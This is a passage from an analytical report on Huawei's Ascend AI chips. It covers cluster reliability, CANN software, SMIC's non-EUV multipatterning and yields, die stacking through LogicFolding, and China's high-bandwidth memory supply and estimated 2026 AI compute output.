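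Systems with more chips also have more frequent failures. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, a 72-chip rack would lose one about every 25 days and an 8,192-chip SuperPoD would lose one about every five hours, not counting failures of cables and switches. Xu said that Huawei had made optical links 100 times more reliable and that the system could switch away from a faulty path within about 100 nanoseconds. Huawei promises 99.8% availability for the 4,096-chip system, or about 18 hours of downtime a year, but customers have yet to confirm that figure. Large systems are also difficult to assemble, and Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks.

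Huawei gives one figure for the combined effect of these losses. Its executives said that new networking had raised the share of rated arithmetic that 100,000-chip clusters use from 20% to 35%, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*. That improvement would be equivalent to adding 75,000 chips to the original cluster. But a report of the same event, 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, describes a gain of 2.75 times over clusters of ordinary eight-chip servers and attributes it to a simulation. The two figures do not match, and neither is an outside measurement. If Nvidia's racks sustained 50% of their rated speed on some job, a SuperPoD running at 35% would match about 850 B300s instead of 1,214, and one running at 20% would match fewer than 500.

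Huawei seems to have become more cautious about the size of its SuperPoDs. In 2025, Xu announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips and 30,000 PFLOPS at FP8. The Ascend 960 SuperPoD that Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and about 8,000 PFLOPS. Huawei plans to link such units over a slower outer network into clusters of up to 512,000 chips, according to Cooter (2026) in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*. The 950 version that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, as 董 (2026) notes in *华为全联接大会*, with the full 8,192 planned for the end of the year.

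Some analysts are more optimistic, including Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley. Quoted in The Straits Times, he argues that better packaging, optical networks and closer co-design of hardware and software are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. That may well be right for decode, where bandwidth matters more and programmers can keep traffic local. For large training runs, there is too little public data to tell.

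### CANN and CUDA

Developers usually describe an AI model in a general framework such as PyTorch instead of writing instructions for the chip directly. A layer of software underneath turns each step into code for the chip, places data in memory and schedules communication between chips. Nvidia's layer is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, which it first released in 2018.

The quality of this software can affect performance as much as a generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. Rated speeds therefore overstate Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's, because CUDA usually lets developers use more of a chip's capacity than CANN does.

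CANN was hard to use partly because of how the chips worked. Older Ascends applied each instruction to a whole block of data, which saves die area but makes programming harder and differs from how Nvidia's chips work. The Ascend 950 also supports the style that CUDA uses, in which a programmer writes code for a single thread and the hardware runs many copies of it at once. Huawei gave up scarce die area to add this feature. Developers still have to convert Nvidia programs to run on an Ascend, but the conversion should be easier.

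Nvidia has kept its lead through a feedback loop with leading AI developers. These developers push its chips to their limits and discover what slows the chips down. Nvidia then fixes the software and adapts the design of its next chips, which attracts the same developers again. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could play the same role for Huawei. They are short of compute, so they have good reason to get more out of each chip, and many publish their models, which makes it easier to share technical details with Huawei.

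There are signs that this has begun. Huawei promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025. By September 2026, outside developers made up 61% of the total, outnumbering Huawei's own for the first time, and more than 5,200 people were active in the CANN community each month, according to 杨. Developers can now install support for Ascend directly from PyTorch's website. But the loop works best when the most demanding users take part, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia for their hardest work when they can get it.

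### What developers train on Ascend and what they only run

Training a leading model is the hardest work, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks or months, and one fault can hold up all of them. Running a finished model is easier, because an operator can divide the users among many separate groups of chips, and the other groups keep working if one fails.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei engineers, it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. The attempt used an older generation of Ascend chips and software, so it is weak evidence about the 950DT, which Huawei designed partly for training.

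DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. Their combined rated arithmetic speed would match that of about 80,000 Nvidia H100s. They would cost about $6 billion at September's prices and take up roughly half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to run its models, but like other leading Chinese developers, it still trains its models largely on Nvidia chips.

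Huawei gives a more favorable account, saying that developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend chips and CANN. 杨 repeats the claim without naming any of the models. The count alone is weak evidence that Ascend can train large models, since a small model needs only a small cluster. The clearest large example is Huawei's own Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained the model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. So training a large model on Ascend is possible, at least for Huawei's own engineers. A leading model trained by an independent developer on tens of thousands of Ascend chips would be much stronger evidence, but no such run is on public record.

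### The new roadmap and the size of the lag

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It bases this on Huawei's 2025 roadmap. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to approach the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that came out in late 2024. Epoch AI also expected Nvidia's chips to reach about 17.5 times the rated performance of Huawei's in 2027, which implies roughly 35 PFLOPS at FP4 for a Rubin chip against 2 PFLOPS for the Ascend 950.

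Huawei then brought its plans forward at its annual conference in September 2026, saying that the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. According to 李, the 960DT is to have 2 PFLOPS at FP8, 4 PFLOPS at FP4 and 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more bandwidth than Huawei had planned a year before. The 960PR improved most. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, notes that its FP4 performance is double what Huawei had led people to expect. At 8 PFLOPS, it would match the performance once planned for the 970, more than a year earlier than that chip was due.

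If Huawei keeps to these dates, the length of the lag will depend on the measure:

| Measure | Huawei chip | Nvidia chip at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 960DT, early 2027 (2 PFLOPS) | H100, 2022 | More than 4 years |
| FP4 arithmetic | 960PR, third quarter of 2027 (8 PFLOPS) | B200, late 2024 | Just under 3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 960DT, early 2027 (9.6 TB/s) | B200, late 2024 (8 TB/s) | Just over 2 years |

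Epoch AI's forecast still looks about right for FP8, which matters more for training, and too pessimistic for the other two measures. The gap at any given time would also be smaller. Rubin would have about 9 times the FP4 throughput of the 960DT and a little over 4 times that of the 960PR, instead of 17.5 times that of the 950. Its memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s would be 2.3 times that of the 960DT.

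Huawei's dates are somewhat credible, because the 950PR arrived in the quarter Xu had promised. But large-scale delivery may still come months after a chip is ready, and the 960PR, like its predecessor, is probably a specialised chip that would do less well in decode or training. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of the new numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet. He also notes that Huawei openly admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

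## Making advanced chips without EUV lithography

SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's newest chips without EUV machines, because export bans have kept ASML from selling any to China. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use EUV for their most advanced chips. SMIC instead uses 193 nm DUV light to form wires 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre. This works, but it is slower and more expensive, and fewer of the dies work, especially large ones.

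### How multipatterning works

Engineers call the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next the pitch. The finest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is:

pitch = 2 × k₁ × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles over which the lens can gather light. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines. The best DUV machines use immersion, a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, to raise NA to 1.35. Their limit is therefore about 71 nm, and foundries usually stay a little above it. For a standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, the same formula gives about 20 nm.

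To get below 71 nm, SMIC prints a coarse pattern and uses it to build a finer one. For the lowest layer of wires, the steps are probably these:

1. Print temporary ridges at a pitch of 130 nm, which one DUV exposure can easily do.
2. Coat the ridges with a thin, even film, then etch straight down. The etching clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each ridge.
3. Dissolve the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 65 nm.
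4. Use these walls as new ridges and repeat steps 2 and 3, which brings the pitch to 32.5 nm.
5. Expose the wafer again to mark where the lines should end, since a circuit needs separate wires and not continuous stripes. Then etch the pattern into the material below.

Stopping after step 3 gives double patterning, and continuing to step 4 gives quadruple patterning. The heise online article *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* instead reports that SMIC exposes and etches some layers repeatedly with slight offsets, apparently up to four times.

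A layer that needs one exposure for the ridges and two for the cuts uses a lithography machine for three times as long as a layer printed with a single exposure, so the same machines produce fewer wafers. The wafer also goes through extra rounds of coating, etching and cleaning, which take more time.

Alignment is also harder. SMIC's finest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which leaves gaps of about 10 nm between them. According to heise online, a DUV model that ASML can still sell to China aligns patterns to within 1.6 nm, while its latest model, which it is not allowed to sell there, is accurate to less than 1 nm. If two exposures each missed by 1.6 nm in opposite directions, the combined error would be about a third of the gap. The walls in steps 2 to 4 align themselves with the ridges, which avoids some of these errors, but any unevenness in the film changes the width and spacing of the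 lines.

Finally, every extra step is another chance to ruin a die. If each step spoiled 0.5% of the dies, 20 extra steps would spoil almost 10%.

### What the teardowns of N+3 found

SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, first appeared in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes it as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

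In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a SemiAnalysis teardown, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through the Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process, and measured both under an electron microscope. The table shows the pitches they found.

| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Likely method on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple patterning |
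| Gates | 57 nm | 57 nm | At least double patterning |
| Lowest metal layer (M0) | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Next metal layer (M1) | 38 nm | 57 nm | Double patterning |
| Third metal layer (M2) | 40 nm | About 40 nm | Double patterning |

SMIC's N+3 process packs 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. These figures use a standard measure that combines the sizes of two common circuit blocks, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a storage element called a flip-flop (40%). TSMC uses some EUV for N6 but spaces its wires further apart than SMIC does. SMIC needed more aggressive design choices to reach about the same density, including giving each transistor only two fins and placing the gate's electrical contact directly on top of the transistor instead of beside it.

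The lowest wires on N+3 are even closer together than those on Intel's latest laptop chips, which use its 18A process and have a pitch of 36 nm in that layer. But Ahmad and Wagner, who compared the pitch of this single layer, estimate that N+3's overall transistor density is 38% lower than that of the densest version of 18A. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* misreports their pitch comparison as showing that the Kirin 9030 Pro has a 10% higher transistor density than Intel's chips.

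### Why "5 nm" is misleading

"6 nm class" would be a fairer description of N+3 than the common "5 nm" or "close to 5 nm". Its transistor density is about 18% below that of TSMC's N5, which has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre and was already in production in 2020.

Even that is generous, because density is a poor measure of speed or power use. Ahmad and Wagner found that the low-power cores in Apple's phone chips are 20% faster on integer tasks than the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core and draw 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. The gap comes partly from Huawei's core design and partly from SMIC's process, since Apple uses much newer TSMC processes.

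SMIC can probably go a little further with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 that would match N5's density but need quadruple patterning on at least one more metal layer, probably two. An N+5 could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would require several new and difficult manufacturing steps. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. If so, Huawei's AI chips would reach N5's density about eight years after TSMC did.

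### Can N+3 make large AI dies?

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 phone chip on N+3, but AI dies are several times larger. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 will not be viable for AI dies because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process will keep yields low. Epoch AI, however, says that SMIC makes the Ascend 950's dies on N+3 and will do the same for the 960. It gives no teardown evidence, but Huawei has been mass-producing the 950PR since early 2026.

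The simple yield formula, Y = e^(−DA), shows how much depends on the number of defects. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies work for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, or 1.37 square centimetres:

- 0.70 = e^(−1.37D), so D is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre.
- At 800 square millimetres, the yield is e^(−0.26 × 8), or about 12%.
- At 400 square millimetres, it is e^(−0.26 × 4), or about 35%.

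This probably explains why Huawei made its dies smaller. The Ascend 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them from TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400. A standard wafer fits roughly 177 dies of 400 square millimetres, ignoring the edges. At a 35% yield, about 62 would work, enough for 31 chips. With a single 800-square-millimetre die per chip, the same wafer would yield only 11. Smaller dies waste less silicon because Huawei can test each one before pairing them and discard only the bad ones.

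The 70% figure is an assumption, though, and the phone chip in the example is the Kirin 9020, which SMIC makes on the older N+2 process. N+3 needs more patterning and may have more defects. The next table shows how the result changes with the starting yield.

| Yield of a 137 mm² phone die | 400 mm² | 665 mm² | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 60% | 54% |

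Actual yields can be higher than this because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies have met specifications, which suggests SMIC is closer to the middle row than the bottom one.

TechInsights and Epoch AI may also mean different things by "viable". TechInsights expects that China could keep developing the process out of national pride even if it fails commercially. An ordinary chip company could not survive on a 13% yield if its rivals had 80%. But Huawei's customers have few alternatives and the state subsidises the industry, so Huawei can probably tolerate yields that would ruin a company in an open market. TechInsights seems right that N+3 is a poor process for large dies, but that has not stopped Huawei from using smaller ones.

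### How much SMIC can make

The Ascend 950 would need only a modest part of China's advanced wafers in 2026, whether the total is closer to Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 a month or Patel and colleagues' 60,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make a little over a million of the chips that year. At a 35% yield, or 31 working chips per wafer, that would take about 2,900 wafers a month. A 13% yield would raise that to about 7,600. Packaging losses would increase both numbers somewhat.

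Phones also take a large share of the wafers. At a 70% yield, a wafer holds about 360 working phone dies the size of the Kirin 9020, so making chips for 10 million phones a year takes about 2,300 wafers a month. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year.

So a shortage of wafers probably didn't hold back Huawei's AI chips in 2026, unless yields were far worse than these, but it may well have held back its competitors' chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than the country's ability to design chips. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That figure covers all of SMIC's processes, most of them much older than N+3, so it doesn't show how busy the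 advanced lines were. But SMIC also told customers to expect higher prices, which is consistent with a shortage.

The Chinese government is spreading advanced chipmaking to more factories. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's group on the government's orders. If Hua Hong can run these processes well, restrictions aimed at SMIC alone will matter less, though Hua Hong would still need the same kinds of imported machines.

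### Huawei's factories and toolmaker

Huawei has also built a network of chip factories in southern China, mostly through companies that do not carry its name. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, reports that one of these companies, PengXinWei, has become an important base for Huawei's chip research and pilot production lines, and that another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Neither is known to make AI chips in large numbers, so for now they probably matter more as places where Huawei can develop manufacturing processes without waiting for SMIC.

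SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker in Shenzhen that works closely with Huawei, is trying to supply factories like these. It presented a wide range of etching, deposition and inspection machines at a trade fair in Shanghai in 2025, and it holds a patent on quadruple patterning with DUV light. Getting a factory to rely on a machine is much harder than exhibiting one, because a faulty tool can ruin thousands of wafers before anyone notices. According to TrendForce, the memory maker JHICC helps by letting Chinese companies test new tools and materials on a working production line.

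### Chinese DUV machines

Li reported in July 2026 that the first Chinese immersion DUV machines were moving towards limited commercial use (*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). Planned output is five a year, compared with 130 for ASML, according to Tom's Hardware.

Five machines could be more useful than that comparison suggests. If each wafer needs 50 passes through an immersion machine, and each machine handles 150 passes an hour around the clock, one machine would support about 2,200 wafers a month and five about 11,000. That would be enough for all of Huawei's Ascend 950s if the machines were as good as ASML's.

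They almost certainly are not. According to heise online, Chinese lithography machines still lag significantly in alignment, which multipatterning depends on. Their reliability is also unknown. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says China announced a similar machine a few years ago, but he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. The new machines will probably take over the less demanding layers first, which would free SMIC's ASML machines for the finest ones.

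Until then, SMIC depends on its imported machines, some of which it may have bought before the rules tightened in 2023. Multipatterning makes foreign parts and servicing more important, because each wafer passes through the machines more often and a small loss of accuracy spoils more dies. A ban on servicing would therefore probably reduce SMIC's advanced output gradually, starting with the largest dies.

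### The EUV prototype and the 15-watt light source

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government was targeting 2028 for working chips, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware still described the machine as a prototype that had not produced any chips.

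EUV light is hard to direct as well as to generate. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors. Each mirror also absorbs part of the light, and so little reaches the wafer that the source has to be powerful.

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, presented an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company says that 90% of the source's components are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production and names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. The industry long treated about 250 watts as the minimum for volume production, and ASML's newest machines use roughly twice that. An early ASML production machine could print about 125 wafers an hour at 250 watts and, with everything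 else equal, would print fewer than eight at 15 watts.

Outside experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Ahn suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results.

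Both experts are from South Korea, whose chipmakers compete with China's, but the history of EUV supports their caution. ASML had a first EUV prototype in 2001, and TSMC did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time, because they know the approach works and some of them have worked on ASML's machines. Even if they make working chips by 2030, they might still not be producing thousands of wafers a month by then.

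### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to stack its dies until it can get EUV. On 25 May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of its semiconductor business, presented what Huawei calls the Tau Scaling Law, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei presents Tau Scaling Law for transistor density and system performance* (2026). The law is more of a design goal, which is to shorten the time signals take to travel instead of shrinking the transistors. He Tingbo said the main technique, LogicFolding, would give Huawei's best chips a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026).

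In LogicFolding, a designer splits a block of circuits between two dies, which a factory bonds face to face. The bond joins tiny copper pads directly, without solder, so the connections can be close enough together for the two dies to work as one. A signal that would have crossed a long wire on a flat chip can travel a short distance to the other die instead. Shorter wires waste less energy and let the chip reach the same speed at a lower voltage.

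Huawei launched the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone on 7 September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). Compared with the flat Kirin 9030 Pro, Huawei claims these improvements:

- Density rises from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre.
- The top clock speed rises from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz.
- At equal performance, the processor's main cores use 41% less power, its graphics unit 58% less and its AI unit 66% less.

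The power figure for the main cores is plausible. TechSoda reports that the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so that drop alone would save about 33%. The research firm Bernstein, cited in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), estimates that the chip narrows Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three.

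Huawei calculates its density figure by counting the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that by the same method, an AMD chip with two stacked dies would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, far above what they expect from Huawei in 2031. Even without stacking, Huawei's figures are about 36% higher than SemiAnalysis's for the same chips.

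It is also unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi describes an upper die that does most of the computing, probably made on N+3, and a lower die that holds the cache and the input/output circuits, probably made on N+2. The major blocks span both dies, with the caches directly under the circuits that use them. But in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) questions how much of the stack is logic, given that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate stacked die for years, although with far fewer connections between the dies.

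Stacking also uses more silicon. The Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies measure about 121 square millimetres each, for a total of about 241, which is 72% more than the Kirin 9030's roughly 140. Huawei is compensating for its weak lithography with this extra silicon and a bonding step that can fail. IT之家 suggests that the overall yield may still be low, since Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive phones.

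### Why Ascend has to wait until 2030

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until the Ascend 990, around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. By then the company will have tried the technique on several generations of phone chips.

Yield is one reason for the delay. The two dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro are exactly the same size, which suggests that the factory bonds whole wafers before cutting them. If so, it can't choose good dies to pair, and a stack works only if both dies happen to be good. At Epoch AI's assumed defect rate, about 49% of phone-sized stacks would work. That would fall to about 12% for two dies of 400 square millimetres each, and to under 2% for two of 800.

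A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but sources disagree on whether China can buy the machines to do this. B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan quoted by TechSoda, says that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control them, and that this pushed Huawei towards bonding whole wafers. Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. Sales figures from Besi, the leading supplier, fit Epoch AI's account better, since China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei may have chosen whole-wafer bonding for other reasons, such as finer connections.

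Heat is the other big problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds, and in a stack the heat from one die has to escape through the other. Nvidia faces the same problem, but it is expected to stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei, and on a 1.6 nm-class process.

Huawei will probably need a third layer of logic or a better process from SMIC to reach its 2031 density target of 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Two layers at its current density could provide at most about 310 million by Huawei's own count. With three layers, power and signals have to pass through the middle die, which takes many more vertical connections. The machines that fill those connections with copper come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and they are under export controls, unlike most bonding tools.

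## Memory supply and how much AI compute China can make

SMIC can make logic dies for more Ascend chips than Huawei can finish, because each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the compute of Nvidia's output that year. More than 40% of Huawei's compute depends on foreign memory.

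### Why memory sets the limit

An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and an Ascend 950DT needs four. Huawei cannot sell a logic die without memory, so its output depends on whichever part runs out first. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips. They also note that Chinese negotiators asked the United States that year to relax its HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

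SK Hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the shares total 101% because of rounding), according to Counterpoint Research figures in 李 (2026), *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, does much better in ordinary working memory (DRAM), where its share of world revenue rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

HBM is made from DRAM but is much harder to manufacture. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides a stack into the DRAM dies that hold the data, a base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that binds the dies together. CXMT faces a different bottleneck in each. The DRAM dies are larger than ordinary ones and must meet stricter standards, so fewer pass. During stacking, dies can crack or warp, and a single bad layer can ruin the stack.

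Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that about 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 are functional and that about 70% of the stacks survive assembly. The overall yield is therefore about 25% (0.35 × 0.70). If each layer carries the same independent risk, only 59% of 12-layer stacks would survive assembly (0.70^(12/8)), which would reduce the overall yield to about 21%.

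### The stockpile

Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips so far has come from Samsung. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

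1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. Only 80% of packages work, so Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same packaging yield.

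The result depends heavily on the share of the stacks Huawei received. If it received 70%, it would have had enough left for only about 150,000 chips. If it received all of them, it would have had enough for about 540,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 in either case.

### Smuggled memory

The American control on HBM applies only to stacks shipped on their own. A smuggler can therefore mount the stacks beside a cheap or non-working processor and ship the package to China, where someone removes the memory and reuses it. Patel and colleagues accused two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, of supplying Samsung memory this way, though by September 2025 they believed this particular trade had stopped. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries.

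Epoch AI estimates the smuggled volume from the monthly revenue of the same two distributors, treating revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte. On this estimate, the memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, bringing the total to 430,000. Memory smuggled in 2026 would be enough for another 80,000 chips, all 950DTs.

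Epoch AI calls these figures highly speculative. They could be too low, because the method misses any smuggler other than these two companies. They could also be too high, because HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, as *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports, based on a Reuters report. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent only a third as much memory.

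### CXMT and XMC

The government of Hefei, a city in eastern China, backed CXMT from its start in 2016 and paid for about 80% of the first phase of its original factory. The company licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers from Qimonda and from foreign competitors. It lost money for almost a decade before making its first annual profit in 2025.

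Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect its HBM capacity to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. That would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary DRAM also earns CXMT a much higher profit margin during the current worldwide memory shortage. CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the expansion largely because they assume the Chinese government will push for it, so their forecast is partly a guess about policy.

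CXMT's HBM3 schedule has also slipped. The company had planned to start mass production in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing ZDNet Korea, later reported that the memory was still in testing and would probably not be ready that year.

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the next generation of HBM. The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* adds that Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing it and that CXMT planned to expand production in 2027.

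In late October, however, Popa said limited production was still up to two months away. The two accounts may differ on whether making samples counts as production. Popa gives a yield of 20% to 30%, against about 70% for SK Hynix, and says that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. SK Hynix has mass-produced HBM3E since 2024, and it and Samsung have moved on to HBM4, according to The Investor.

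Huawei's other domestic source of HBM is XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC. Zuhair reports in *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* that XMC has been working with Huawei on HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it.

### Huawei's own memory designs

Huawei gets around part of the shortage by using cheaper memory. The Ascend 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, which Huawei describes as its own low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR also has the same memory capacity as the 910C but only half the memory bandwidth. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which does the work that needs the most bandwidth.

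The source of the 950DT's memory is less clear. Huawei has not named a supplier for the HBM it ships, and no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

Huawei is also developing a more ambitious design, which it will present at a chip conference in February 2027. The memory has 4,096 data connections and consists of five wafers bonded directly together, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. That is twice as many connections as standard HBM4 has (王, 2026, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*). Each connection can therefore run at half the speed and the stack will still deliver the same bandwidth, which would suit a manufacturer with slower DRAM.

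The drawback of bonding whole wafers is again low yield. Even if 85% to 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, as on a mature DRAM process, all five layers would work in only 44% to 59% of stacks. 李 notes that the conference accepts only designs that their makers have built and measured, but that is still far from mass production. 王 adds that it is unclear whether the design is connected to the memory planned for Ascend.

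### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory can support. It converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing 8-bit speeds, or 16-bit speeds for the 910C. The table reproduces the calculation.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR-type memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
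| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **0.59** | **880,000** |

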